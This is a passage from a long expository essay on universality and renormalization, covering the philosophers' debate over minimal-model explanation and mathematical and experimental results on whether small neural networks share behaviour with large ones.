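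According to Batterman and Rice, the automaton and real fluids share locality (particles affect only their surroundings), conservation laws and symmetry, but not every symmetry is enough. An automaton from the 1970s used a square grid, which has four directions. It was also local and conserved particles and momentum, yet its large-scale flow depended on the direction of the grid lines. Six directions are enough to remove that dependence. Physicists learned this by deriving the large-scale equations for each grid, which supports Batterman and Rice's claim that shared features need a separate argument. The derivation usually averages over sites and treats the grid spacing as small compared with the scale of the flow, so it need not involve renormalization. The collision rules still affect the viscosity, which is non-universal.

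### Sons and daughters

Batterman and Rice extend their account to biology with an argument by the geneticist Ronald Fisher (not the physicist Michael Fisher), which explains why so many species have about as many males as females. Every animal has one father and one mother. Suppose 400 males and 600 females produce 1,200 offspring. The males average three offspring each and the females two. A parent of ten sons can expect 30 grandchildren, and a parent of ten daughters only 20. An inherited tendency to have sons therefore spreads until the numbers are equal and the advantage disappears.

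It isn't obvious what corresponds to renormalization in this model. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, points out that nobody has applied comparable mathematics to it or based an argument on scale invariance. Populations with many different starting ratios all approach 1:1, but this resembles renormalization only superficially. The 1:1 ratio is a fixed point of natural selection, which changes one population over many generations, whereas renormalization changes the scale at which we describe a system. The approach to 1:1 doesn't show that a species' other characteristics are irrelevant.

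Simple algebra shows that some details don't affect the sex ratio that selection favours. Suppose parents raise M sons, a fraction v of them survive to breed, and the next generation has G members. Each survivor fathers G/(vM) of them on average. Before we know whether a son will survive, his expected number of offspring is v times that, or G/M. The survival rate cancels, so half of all sons could die after leaving their parents without changing the favoured ratio.

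Other details do affect the sex ratio that selection favours. If raising a son takes twice the resources of raising a daughter, selection favours two daughters for every son. In some wasps, brothers compete for mates where they hatch. William Hamilton calculated in 1967 that if n mothers lay eggs in one such place, selection favours a share of sons equal to (n − 1)/2n, which is 25 per cent for two mothers and 45 per cent for ten.

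Fisher's model thus comes with arguments that particular details are irrelevant, but no general method for finding the details that matter. Rodriguez objects that Batterman uses "universality" so broadly that it covers pendulums, whose period depends on their length and not on their material. In that sense almost any general law is universal. The evidence for the Ising model's exponents is much more specific, and calling another model universal does not provide such evidence.

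### Lange's objections

Marc Lange published three objections to Batterman and Rice in 2015. One is that their account lets explanation run both ways. If a model explains a fluid because both belong to the same universality class, the fluid should explain the model equally well, yet scientists never explain a simple model's behaviour by pointing to a messy real system. McKenna answers that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain, which is why many different systems behave alike. The model is one of these systems, so neither it nor the fluid explains the other. This answers the objection, but on McKenna's reading a minimal model explains nothing by itself, and the irrelevance argument provides the whole explanation.

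Lange also argues that the account is a common-features account, because flowing to the same fixed point is a feature all members of the class share. McKenna accepts that we can call this a common feature. But it does not settle how accurate a model must be, and it explains something only when we know what the coarse-graining discards and keeps. I could not find this feature by inspecting a magnet and a fluid.

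 Someone has to work through the coarse-graining first, so Lange's version of the account needs the irrelevance argument as well.

Lange also objects that Batterman and Rice demand too much. He argues that if a symmetry explains how a fluid behaves, the explanation can be complete even if it leaves open why the symmetry holds. McKenna replies that without answers to the three questions, the automaton's agreement with real fluids might be a "helpful coincidence of mathematical detail", and that we could still use the automaton to investigate or predict, but not to explain. Lange had cited Michael Fisher's remark that a good model, like a good caricature, emphasizes the most important features. Batterman agrees with the remark but, in a reply similar to McKenna's, asks why those features are the important ones.

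Lange is right about one of the three questions, because we can use the fact that water and a magnet both extend in three dimensions without knowing why they do. But we can't tell whether sharing three dimensions is enough unless we know why their other differences are irrelevant.

### What would have changed the outcome

Alexander Reutlinger also defends explanation by common features, and compares renormalization with the textbook explanation of the ideal gas law. All dilute gases obey the same law because they consist of huge numbers of molecules following the same mechanics. Rodriguez finds the comparison useful but incomplete, because gases share a kind of constituent, whereas the Ising model and a fluid share only features of the whole system. These are the number of dimensions, d, and the number of components, n, of the order parameter, the quantity (such as magnetization) that becomes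 nonzero at the transition.

Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, argue that an explanation must show how the outcome would differ if the conditions differed. Renormalization does this because it implies that a system with a different number of dimensions, a different symmetry or a sufficiently different range of forces would belong to another universality class. They add that this dependence was the real puzzle, since mean-field theory already implied that very different systems share exponents. That theory wrongly gave them the same exponents in every number of dimensions.

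The expansion near four dimensions makes the dependence explicit. To first order, in a formula that Franklin (2018) quotes in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, the specific-heat exponent is

α ≈ (4 − n)(4 − d) / (2(n + 8))

For a fluid or a single-axis magnet in three dimensions, n is 1 and the formula gives 0.17. Changing n to 3, for a magnet whose moments can point in any direction, lowers it to 0.05. Changing d to 4 gives 0. The approximation is crude, since the best value for the first case is 0.11, but it shows which changes matter and whether they raise or lower the result.

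This account also accommodates exceptions well. In the eight-vertex model, the exponents vary with a four-spin coupling even though dimension, symmetry and range stay the same. Saatsi and Reutlinger can add that coupling to the list of things the outcome depends on. The model is harder to reconcile with Batterman's claim that renormalization shows that dimension and symmetry are the only relevant features. His claim holds for many critical points, but not for those with a marginal coupling.

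### Is the explanation causal?

Batterman and Reutlinger have both described the explanation as noncausal. In *Universality caused*, Sullivan (2019) argues that their reasons are weak. She contrasts the explanation with that of why a parent cannot divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children, where arithmetic explains the failure and nothing about strawberries matters.

Many causal explanations leave out causal details, so leaving them out is not enough reason to call renormalization noncausal. For example, a balloon drifts towards the front of an accelerating plane whether it holds helium or hydrogen. The pressure difference in the cabin air explains the drift in both cases, without any mention of how the gases differ.

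Reutlinger argues that a renormalization step relates two mathematical descriptions, neither of which happens before the other. Sullivan replies that no abstraction is an event, and that the test is whether the coarser description still tracks the physical system, a connection Sullivan calls a causal tether. The original energy function describes real interactions, and the coarse-grained one describes the same interactions at a larger scale.

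Others say the explanation lies in the abstract space of models. Sullivan points out that weather forecasters also compare sets of models, and that each of those models still represents causes of the weather. None of this proves that the explanation is causal, and Sullivan claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

For someone who wants to use a toy model, the model's link to the system it represents matters more than what the model is called. Arz's block rule with a large α, for example, breaks that link by erasing the magnetization.

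### Two versions of renormalization

Franklin imagines a traveller who finds that in every house of a foreign country, the youngest child sleeps with the head lower than the feet. One family says that this makes children taller, another that it keeps them cool, and so on. Each answer may explain one family's habit, but together they do not explain why all the families share it. Likewise, deriving the same exponents separately for five systems does not explain why the systems share them. Franklin argues that explaining this requires finding a feature that all five have in common and showing that it is sufficient for the common behaviour.

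Franklin argues that real-space renormalization, which groups spins into blocks, does not meet this standard. It can show that the exponents stay the same when second-neighbour bonds are added to a lattice of spins, but not when the spins are replaced with a fluid. Physicists can relabel up and down spins as full and empty cells, but treating a fluid as a set of such cells is a separate assumption that renormalization does not justify.

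The field-theoretic version starts from a smooth field φ and can classify all possible additions to the energy at once. Enlarging the scale by a factor b multiplies the coefficient of a term with p powers of φ by b raised to the power

p − d(p − 2)/2

In three dimensions this power is 1 for φ⁴, 0 for φ⁶ and −1 for φ⁸, and it keeps falling for higher terms. The effect of any high powers of φ that the molecules of a particular fluid contribute should therefore fade. Strictly, the formula holds near the Gaussian fixed point, and physicists need further approximations to extend the conclusion to the Ising fixed point. Franklin concludes that this version explains universality because it covers every system with the right dimension and order parameter.

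Batterman objects that the argument assumes what it should explain. The field φ already leaves out the molecules, and its energy contains only even powers of φ because physicists have built in the symmetry between up and down. Physicists must first show that this energy describes the real system, which Batterman considers a task for real-space methods. The objection is strong for fluids, because the symmetry between liquid and vapour is not exact.

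Franklin objects that the real-space methods Batterman recommends start from spins. He also admits that physicists cannot in practice write down the terms that distinguish one fluid from another, and that neither version gives a complete derivation from the molecules upwards. Magnets with a slight preference for one axis provide some indirect support, because physicists can link a term in the energy to a physical detail and correctly predict a change of universality class. That term is relevant, however, so the successful prediction only suggests that the irrelevant terms have a similar physical meaning. The case for placing real fluids in the Ising class still depends heavily on measured exponents.

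### Do we need infinite systems?

Only a system with an infinite correlation length can flow all the way to the critical fixed point, and real samples are finite. Batterman accepts that renormalization theory uses the flow near the fixed point to explain how finite samples behave, but maintains that physicists need infinite systems to locate that point. Saatsi and Reutlinger grant this for the sake of argument. They regard the fixed point as an indispensable instrument that represents nothing in the sample, because no part of the explanation concerns what would happen if the fixed point were different.

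Wu (2021), in *Explaining Universality*, argues that infinite systems are dispensable. Wu starts from an example by the philosopher John Norton. As a sphere of radius 1 stretches into longer and longer capsules, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2, the ratio for an infinitely long cylinder. If it stretches into longer and longer ellipsoids instead, the ratio approaches 2.36, although the limiting shape is the same cylinder. An infinite system can therefore have a property that the finite ones do not approach. Wu asks whether the explanation needs that property.

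Under renormalization, a finite system never reaches the fixed point, as an infinite critical system does. But physicists calculate critical exponents from the flow near the fixed point, where it is approximately linear, and large finite systems pass through that region. Wu proves that under certain conditions, sorting systems by whether they pass through this region gives the same universality classes as sorting them by whether they reach the fixed point.

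A rough calculation supports Wu's view for real materials. A sample one centimetre across, with atoms 0.3 nanometres apart, allows about 25 doublings of the block size. In the three-dimensional Ising class, each doubling shrinks the most persistent irrelevant detail by a factor of about 1.8, so 25 doublings shrink it by a factor of almost two million. A simulated lattice 32 sites wide allows only five doublings, which shrink it by a factor of about 18. Finite size is harmless in a laboratory magnet but can cause noticeable errors in a small simulation.

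### Trusting a model on shared features alone

A model and its target may share every feature on a plausible list of those that matter, even though nobody can show that their differences are irrelevant. This is the usual situation when researchers study a small neural network in place of a large one. Most of these philosophers wrote about explanation, not trust, but their positions imply different answers about whether to trust such a model.

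| View | May we trust the model? |
|---|---|
| Lange | Yes, if the shared features are the ones responsible for the behaviour |
| Batterman and Rice, McKenna | Not as an explanation, though it may be useful for investigation and prediction |
| Saatsi and Reutlinger | Only as far as we know how the outcome depends on the shared features |
| Sullivan | Only if the omitted details make no difference, whether or not the explanation is causal |
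| Franklin | Not until someone shows that the shared features are sufficient, by renormalization or another method |
| Rodriguez | Yes, if renormalization has already established the class; otherwise the class is only an empirical generalization |
| Wu | No direct answer, but the target's finite size is not in itself a reason for distrust |

The eight-vertex model is a good test of Lange's answer. It shares every feature on the usual list with the square-lattice Ising model, but has different exponents. Lange could point out that the two models do not share the four-spin coupling, but a difference in their second-neighbour bonds would leave the exponents unchanged. To know which difference matters, physicists had to find out that the four-spin coupling is marginal and the second-neighbour coupling is irrelevant. Lange's condition is reasonable, but a list of shared features is not enough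 to show that a model meets it.

Similar critical exponents don't reliably show that systems belong to the same universality class. Batterman reproduces data from 1971 in which the exponent β is 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.359 for superfluid helium, and he assigns all three to the same class. But physicists now place superfluid helium in a different class, because its order parameter has two components, while those of carbon dioxide and xenon have one.

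McKenna's distinction between prediction and explanation fits the history of the Ising model better. In 1964 physicists had no irrelevance argument, but they had measured β in xenon and found it close to the model's value. They therefore had good reason to use the model for β in similar fluids, but much less reason to trust it for quantities nobody had measured or for systems as different as superfluid helium.

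## Mathematical results on universality in neural networks

Theorists have shown that in several simplified kinds of neural network, certain details don't affect certain quantities, mostly the statistics of untrained networks or the average errors of trained ones. Some of these results nearly meet all four requirements of a universality argument, but none shows that the features and circuits in a small network recur in a large one.

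### Why very wide networks become Gaussian

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units and random weights. Its output for an input x is

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ a_i σ(w_i · x)

Here w_i contains the weights into unit i, a_i is the weight out of it, and σ is the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies. Every unit has its own independent weights, so f(x) is a sum of n independent random numbers. If their variance is finite, then by the central limit theorem, f(x) becomes Gaussian as n grows, and the outputs for several inputs become jointly Gaussian. Such a random function is called a Gaussian process. Its covariance K(x, x′), called the kernel, measures how similarly a random network responds to two inputs.

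In this infinite-width limit, the output distribution no longer depends on the shape of the distribution of the outgoing weights. Suppose σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and the incoming weights are Gaussian. If the outgoing weights are also Gaussian, the fourth cumulant of the output, divided by its squared variance, is 15/n. If they are +1 or −1 at random, it is 3/n. With 10 units the values are 1.5 and 0.3, so the two networks have clearly different output distributions. With 10,000 units both values are below 0.002. Outgoing weights with infinite variance, such as Cauchy-distributed ones, are again an exception.

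The shape of the incoming weights' distribution can still matter, because widening the layer adds units but no inputs. If the input is a single number, w_i · x has the same shape of distribution as w_i, and that shape affects the kernel. In deeper layers, every unit sums over n others, so the shape of the weight distribution also stops mattering as n grows.

The kernel still depends on everything else about the architecture, including the activation function, the depth and the variances of the weights. For 1,000 inputs it consists of 500,500 different numbers, and none of them becomes negligible as the network gets wider. Two very wide networks with different activation functions therefore remain different. The limit shows only that one kind of randomness doesn't affect the result, which is a much weaker claim than universality across architectures.

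### How the simplest limit loses the features

The Gaussian limit describes a network before training. What happens during training depends on how the network's output scales with width, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in their review of the field, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

With the factor 1/√n above, a step of gradient descent changes each outgoing weight by an amount proportional to 1/√n. In a network of 10,000 units, that is about one per cent of the weight's size. The output can still change a lot, because it adds up n such changes, each multiplied by another 1/√n. The weights into the hidden units also change by only about 1/√n, so the activations of these units barely change, and at infinite width they don't change at all.

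Theorists call this regime lazy. The output then depends linearly on the changes in the weights, and training is equivalent to a form of regression with a fixed kernel, which mathematicians can solve. But the network keeps the random features it started with, so lazy theories often overestimate how many examples a real network needs. Still, there is some evidence that language models come close to this regime during fine-tuning.

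Dividing the output by n instead of √n gives a different limit. The initial output then shrinks to zero as the width grows, and the weights have to move substantially to fit the data. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 hidden units to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the loss fell, and the incoming weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

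The lazy limit is the wrong simplification for studying learned features because it erases them, much as Arz's block rule with a large α erases what it should preserve. The feature-learning limit avoids this problem, and engineers already use it to choose learning rates for large models from experiments on small ones. However, it is much harder to solve, because the whole population of hidden units changes during training. Simon and colleagues report that many theorists believe practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, but that nobody has stated this belief precisely or proved it.

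### Universality classes of activation functions

An infinitely wide layer still depends on its activation function. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) showed that much of this dependence disappears when signals pass through many layers.

Let K_ℓ be the mean square of the weighted sums that enter the units of layer ℓ. In a very wide network with random weights,

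K_(ℓ+1) = C_b + C_W g(K_ℓ)

where g(K) is the average of σ(z)² for a Gaussian z with variance K. C_b is the variance of the constants that the units add, and C_W is the variance of the weights multiplied by the width. To get from one layer to the next, the calculation averages over everything in the earlier layer except K_ℓ, much as a physicist averages over short-distance fluctuations.

For ReLU, g(K) is K/2. If C_b is 0 and C_W is 2.2, each layer multiplies K by 1.1, and after 50 layers the signal is 117 times as strong. If C_W is 1.8, half a per cent of the signal is left. At C_W = 2 the signal stays constant, which is why engineers already used this value. Roberts and colleagues call such a setting critical. They require that a small difference between two inputs neither grows nor shrinks exponentially, whether the inputs differ in size or in direction. This gives two conditions for the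 two adjustable parameters, C_b and C_W, as at the critical point of a fluid.

| Activation functions | Critical C_W | Critical C_b | Signal strength K at criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 0 | Constant |
| tanh, sine | 1 | 0 | Falls as 1/ℓ |
| SWISH | 1.99 | 0.56 | Approaches 14.3, but only from below |
| GELU | 1.98 | 0.17 | Approaches 3.6, but only from above |
| Sigmoid, softplus | None | None | Grows or settles exponentially |

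SWISH, GELU and softplus are all smooth versions of ReLU, but they behave differently in a deep network. Softplus has no critical setting, and neither does the sigmoid, because it would need a negative variance. Tanh and the sine function are in the same class because both are zero at zero and have a nonzero slope there. For both, K falls in inverse proportion to the depth. As in a magnet, the exponent is universal but the coefficient depends on the function, so after 100 layers K is about 0.005 for tanh and 0.01 for the sine.

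However, one exponent differs between functions in the class. When two inputs differ in direction, the squared distance between their signals falls as a power of the depth. That power is 1 for every odd activation function in the class, such as tanh, but the formula from Roberts and colleagues gives 0.8 for a function whose Taylor series begins z + z²/2 − z³/3. The power varies continuously with the function's quadratic term. The eight-vertex model caused a similar problem for the Ising class.

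This is the most complete analogue of the physical argument. It includes a specific quantity, a coarse-graining that preserves it, and fixed points reachable by setting two parameters. One can calculate whether a given activation function leads to one of these fixed points.

In a network of finite width, the corrections to the Gaussian description grow with every layer, and their size depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width. They are therefore relevant in the renormalization sense, and a deep network of fixed width moves away from the infinite-width limit. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 units has a ratio of 0.01, and one with 100 layers of that width has a ratio of 0.1. This suggests that a smaller network can stand in for a larger one if it has the same ratio. Four layers of 400 units have the same ratio as 100 layers of 10,000, so the leading corrections should be of similar size.

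All of these calculations concern fully connected networks before training. The book later shows that the same ratio controls how much a network's internal representations change as it learns. But the classes describe how random layers transmit signals, so two trained networks with tanh units belong to the same class even if one has learned to add numbers and the other to recognize faces.

### Earlier analogies between depth and renormalization

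An older idea is that the layers of a trained network coarse-grain the data. A network that recognizes images often detects edges in its first layers and whole objects in later ones. In 2014 Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab made this precise for stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, simple networks that learn a probability distribution. They mapped each layer to a step of a variational form of renormalization. When they trained a stack on arrangements of Ising spins, its units came to represent local blocks of spins, much like Kadanoff's.

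The analogy has two weaknesses. First, block averaging always removes the shortest distances first, whereas a classifier removes whatever doesn't help predict labels, so a network trained to distinguish silk from cotton has to keep the fine weave. Second, a fixed point makes sense only for a step that repeats, but each layer of a trained network has its own weights and so applies a different step. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) states that, to its authors' knowledge, this line of work had not produced an analytical prediction of how well a network generalizes.

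Recent papers have tried to strengthen the connection between renormalization and neural networks. *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, training brings the parameters that describe a network's feature layer to the fixed point that renormalization of the data would reach. The proof assumes that such a fixed point exists and that the data follow the kind of energy function physicists use for magnets, which may not be true of photographs and text. Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, instead interpret the infinite-width limit as a fixed point and finite-width corrections as perturbations of it. They stress that gradient descent is not a form of renormalization, since the two processes operate in different spaces.

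### Replacing real data with Gaussian data

Some theorems simplify the data that a model learns from. In a random-feature model, the first layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the output weights. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a hidden unit, scaled to have variance 1. For a ReLU unit, the output has the same mean, the same variance and the same covariance with z as

0.40 + 0.50 z + 0.30 ξ

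where ξ is independent Gaussian noise. *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020) proves that substituting such Gaussian features for the real ones leaves the training and test errors unchanged in a certain limit. In this limit the numbers of examples, features and inputs all grow in proportion to one another.

The errors depend on the features through an optimization problem, so it isn't enough to show that sums of many features are nearly Gaussian. The proof therefore replaces the original features with Gaussian ones a little at a time and shows that the combined effect of all the replacements vanishes. To bound each effect, it compares the trained model with one trained without the example whose features are being replaced.

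This is a strong kind of universality, because the errors that engineers care about depend on the features only through their means and covariances. The proof shows directly, without coarse-graining, that the other details have no effect. That would satisfy Franklin, who allows methods other than renormalization. But the theorem also shows that these models are limited, since the substitute is a linear function of z plus noise. In this limit, a random-feature model can do no better than a noisy linear one.

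The equivalence fails when one of its conditions is not met. According to *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025), random features behave non-universally when the amount of data grows as the square of the number of inputs, d (quadratic scaling). There are about d²/2 pairwise products of the inputs, so a model with that many examples can begin to learn from terms that the substitute above represents as noise.

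Classification can break the equivalence even without extra data. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) studies data in which each class is a mixture of underlying factors. Suppose, for example, that two classes have mean scores of +1.1 and −1.1 along the one direction that separates them, and that the noise in this direction has variance 1. If the noise is Gaussian, a classifier that uses the sign of the score is wrong 13.6 per cent of the time. If the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the scores of the first class are 0.1 and 2.1, and the classifier is never wrong, even though the means and variances are the same as before. The central limit theorem doesn't remove this difference, because the classifier relies on a single direction and does not average over many.

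*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) extends the study of such failures to models that minimize an average loss. The condition that fails in the example matters for real networks because a network learns features by finding the few directions that are informative about its task. Gaussian data are therefore a safer substitute for real data when a model has fixed random features than when it learns its own.

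### Sorting patterns by how easily a network learns them

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) applies both coarse-graining and rescaling to trained networks. It starts with a very wide network trained by gradient descent with added random noise. After long training, the network's weights follow a probability distribution like that of spins at a fixed temperature. The noise strength κ plays the role of the temperature.

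The kernel of such a network has modes, which are patterns over the space of inputs. Any function that the network can compute is a sum of these patterns. Mode k has an eigenvalue λ_k, which measures how readily the network expresses that pattern. For many real data sets the eigenvalues follow a power law,

λ_k ∝ k^(−1−α)

so the first few patterns are easy to learn and the later ones get progressively harder. The function to be learned also has a component in each mode, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues assume that its square falls as k^(−1−β). In their theory α and β describe the data and the network, and have nothing to do with the critical exponents of a magnet.

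After training on P examples, the network's average prediction contains a fraction

λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

of the correct component in mode k. This fraction is near 1 when λ_k is much larger than κ/P and near 0 when it is much smaller. If the eigenvalues are exactly k^(−1−α), the fraction is one half at

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

With α = 1 and κ = 1, the number of learnable modes is about the square root of the number of examples. Training on 10,000 examples makes about 100 modes learnable, and training on 40,000 makes about 200.

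| Mode | Fraction learned from 10,000 examples | Fraction learned from 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 80% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 80% |
| 200 | 20% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4% |

The threshold is gradual, and its position depends strongly on the data. If α is 0.2, 10,000 examples make about 2,150 modes learnable.

### Removing modes and rescaling

The modes give the theory a notion of scale. High modes correspond to short distances in a magnet, and each coarse-graining step averages over the highest remaining modes. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* had already used this procedure and found that removing modes the network cannot learn changes the effective noise for the rest. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that this approach predicts power-law learning curves for many real data sets.

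That paper did not rescale, however, and without rescaling one cannot tell whether a change to the model grows or shrinks from step to step. Peraza Coppola and colleagues added rescaling. After removing the highest modes, they stretch the numbering of the others so that the list has its original length. They also rescale the network's output so that the term with the eigenvalues keeps its form. If a step shortens the list by a factor of b, the ratio P/κ grows by a factor of b^(1+α).

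Suppose again that α = 1 and κ = 1, with 10,000 examples and a list of 1,600 modes, of which about 100 are learnable. Removing the upper half of the list leaves 800 modes. Stretching their numbering to run to 1,600 again moves the threshold from 100 to 200, and P/κ grows from 10,000 to 40,000. After four such steps, the threshold reaches 1,600, the end of the list, so no unlearnable modes are left. Because P/κ grows with each step, it is a relevant parameter, like the distance of a magnet from its critical temperature, and its initial value determines how many steps the flow takes to end.

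### A term that couples every mode

So far each mode behaves independently, as in any Gaussian theory. Real networks have finite width, which makes the modes interact. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent this with a quartic term in the energy,

P U [Σ (f_k − y_k)²]²

where f_k is the network's output in mode k, y_k is the correct value, and U sets the strength of the interaction. The same term arises if someone adds the fourth power of the error to the training loss. Other departures from the ideal case, such as a different loss function or a finite learning rate, may also produce it with a different U. If so, these details would matter only through one number. Peraza Coppola and colleagues consider this plausible, because it is common in physics, but they do not prove it.

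The term resembles the φ⁴ term in the theory of magnets, but in that theory the field interacts with itself only at the same point in space. The bracket in this term contains the total squared error, so every mode interacts with every other, however far apart they are on the list.

This changes how the interaction grows. In a magnet, the φ⁴ term has one growth exponent, its scaling dimension. For the network, ordinary power counting gives an exponent of 2β when β = 1 + α, but it treats the discrete modes as a continuous range. That works only when the summed quantities vary smoothly from one mode to the next. Random fluctuations don't vary smoothly, because they are independent across modes. When two factors in the interaction fluctuate together, they must come from the same mode, and the calculation loses one factor of b.

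Corrections of the same order in U can therefore grow at different rates. Peraza Coppola and colleagues replace the single scaling dimension with a scaling interval, which here runs from 2β − 1 to 2β. With α = 1 and β = 2, halving the list strengthens the interaction by a factor between 8 and 16. An interaction is strictly relevant if the whole interval is positive and strictly irrelevant if the whole interval is negative.

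### Why more data makes networks more alike

Peraza Coppola and colleagues find that any interaction is relevant unless it contains explicit negative powers of k. This is nearly the reverse of the theory of the Ising model, where almost every change to the energy is irrelevant. On a strict reading, their Gaussian fixed point fails the requirement of having few relevant directions.

They also obtain universality by giving the relevant terms fewer steps in which to grow. In the example above, the flow needed four halvings with 10,000 examples. With 40,000 examples it needs only three, because the threshold starts at 200. The interaction starts four times as strong, because P multiplies U, but it misses one step of growth by a factor between 8 and 16. At the threshold, it is therefore only a quarter to a half as strong as with 10,000 examples. As P increases further, the network approaches a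 Gaussian process, and networks that differed in U become more similar. Particle physicists call the corresponding property of the strong nuclear force asymptotic freedom.

Convergence to the universal limit can be very slow. In simulations with α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the largest part of the Gaussian error falls as P^(−1/6) and the slowest correction as P^(−1/3). The ratio of the correction to the error therefore falls only as P^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections may be significant at any realistic amount of data. A practical network may therefore never get close to the universal limit.

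The behavior that survives in the limit is also less universal than the critical exponents of a magnet. The error in the average prediction falls as P^(−β/(1+α)), so its exponent changes continuously with α and β. A physicist can look up the critical exponents of a three-dimensional fluid without knowing which fluid it is, but predicting a learning curve requires first measuring the spectrum of the data and the target for the particular network.

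In simulations by Peraza Coppola and colleagues, the theory predicted the error in each mode more accurately than either the Gaussian theory or a simple first-order correction. The largest remaining deviations were near the threshold between learnable and unlearnable modes. They also used the flow to match a system with 500 examples to one with 1,000. After they adjusted κ and U as the theory prescribes, the errors in the shared modes agreed. Someone with a toy model would want this kind of calculated rule for changing the small system so that it reproduces part of the large one.

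### Conditions of the theory

These results hold for weakly nonlinear networks, in which the quartic term is a small correction to a solvable theory. Networks whose features change greatly during training may fall outside this range. The theory also assumes power-law data and strong regularization. Under strong regularization, it predicts the same error on training examples as on new ones, so it cannot describe overfitting. Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave a quantitative comparison with real-world networks to future work.

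If β is negative, the fine patterns contain most of what the network has to learn. The exponent 2β is then also negative, so the interaction becomes more important with more data and the Gaussian fixed point is unstable. The universal limit therefore breaks down for these targets. Blake Bordelon and colleagues had found that feature learning on targets of this kind changes the exponent with which the error of a two-layer linear network falls during training.

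Theory has not yet explained the power laws that engineers measure in large models. Simon and colleagues write that no framework can reliably predict the exponents in advance from the data and the architecture. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) continues the work on power-law spectra by studying how learning proceeds over time, but random-feature models do not learn features.

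### No agreed notion of scale

Peraza Coppola and colleagues point out that, unlike physics, machine learning has no precise and generally accepted notion of scale for data or models. In a magnet, scale is distance. For neural networks, Roberts and colleagues instead use the number of layers, Peraza Coppola and colleagues use the modes of a kernel, and Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, uses the spectrum of each layer's weight matrix. Martin argues that the best-trained layers have a power-law spectrum with an exponent near 2, and that this value is a marginal point of the proposed renormalization-group flow.

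Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, coarse-grained the hidden units themselves. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and then abruptly learns to handle new ones much later. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 97, repeating the run 30 times. Hidden units have no positions, so they had to construct a distance. They calculated how strongly each pair was coupled through the loss, and arranged the units on a line so that strongly coupled ones were close together. Then they merged neighbours in pairs, as Kadanoff had done with spins, and tracked the couplings between nearest and second neighbours. The resulting exponents agreed to within 1 to 10 per cent with those they measured directly from the training runs.

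The agreement is encouraging, but the constructed space is a poor substitute for a lattice. The closest pairs are only about twice as strongly coupled as the most distant ones, so the interactions are hardly short-range. Some of this decay with distance would appear even with random couplings, because the method places strongly coupled units close together. More importantly, one merging step multiplies small changes by 1.57 in one direction and by −1.62 in the other, so both directions are relevant. The calculation gives exponents, but without an irrelevant direction it does not show that any detail of the network loses its influence.

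The choice of scale would matter less if different choices gave the same exponents. This happened on the square lattice, where moving bonds before removing spins gave the same exponents as removing spins first. Chen and colleagues checked their exponents against direct measurements on the same kind of network, but nobody has shown that coarse-graining one trained network by layers, by modes and by units gives the same exponents.

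## Experiments that compare trained networks

Physicists matched the Ising model's exponents to those of real fluids years before they could explain the match. Researchers can test neural networks in the same way, by training many that differ in size, design or starting weights and checking whether some large-scale quantity matches across them. The match is most precise for the loss. It is less clear whether the networks also learn the same things, and the answer depends on how researchers measure similarity.

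### Loss curves that collapse

A neural scaling law is a power law that relates a network's loss to its size, its data or the compute (number of arithmetic operations) spent on training it. For compute c it has the form

L = L₀ + a c^(−b)

Here L₀ is the irreducible loss, the part that more compute cannot remove, for instance because the next word of a text is never fully predictable. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the rest of the loss by 11 per cent.

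A scaling law usually describes only the loss at the end of training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared the loss throughout training. They trained transformers, the architecture behind language models, with about 10 to 80 million parameters. Some predicted small images piece by piece, and others predicted the next move in recorded chess games. They also trained seven-layer fully connected networks on an artificial task.

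The same compute can train a large network briefly or a small one for longer, and one choice gives the lowest loss. Qiu and colleagues estimated this compute-optimal training length for each size. They then plotted each run against the fraction x of its training that was complete, and divided the reducible loss by its final value in the same run:

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

After this rescaling, the curves for all sizes fell on top of one another. The group judged how closely they matched by comparing the spread between curves with the spread between runs of a single size that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. With a constant learning rate (the size of the training steps), the two spreads were similar. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the spread between rescaled curves was smaller than the spread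 between seeds for as much as the last half of training.

A run whose loss is low by chance near the end of training usually had a low loss by chance shortly before, so dividing the curve by its own final loss cancels much of the random variation. The rescaling also forces every curve to equal 1 at the end. But rescaling can't fully explain the close agreement between curves, because it applies equally to runs with a constant learning rate, and they agree less closely.

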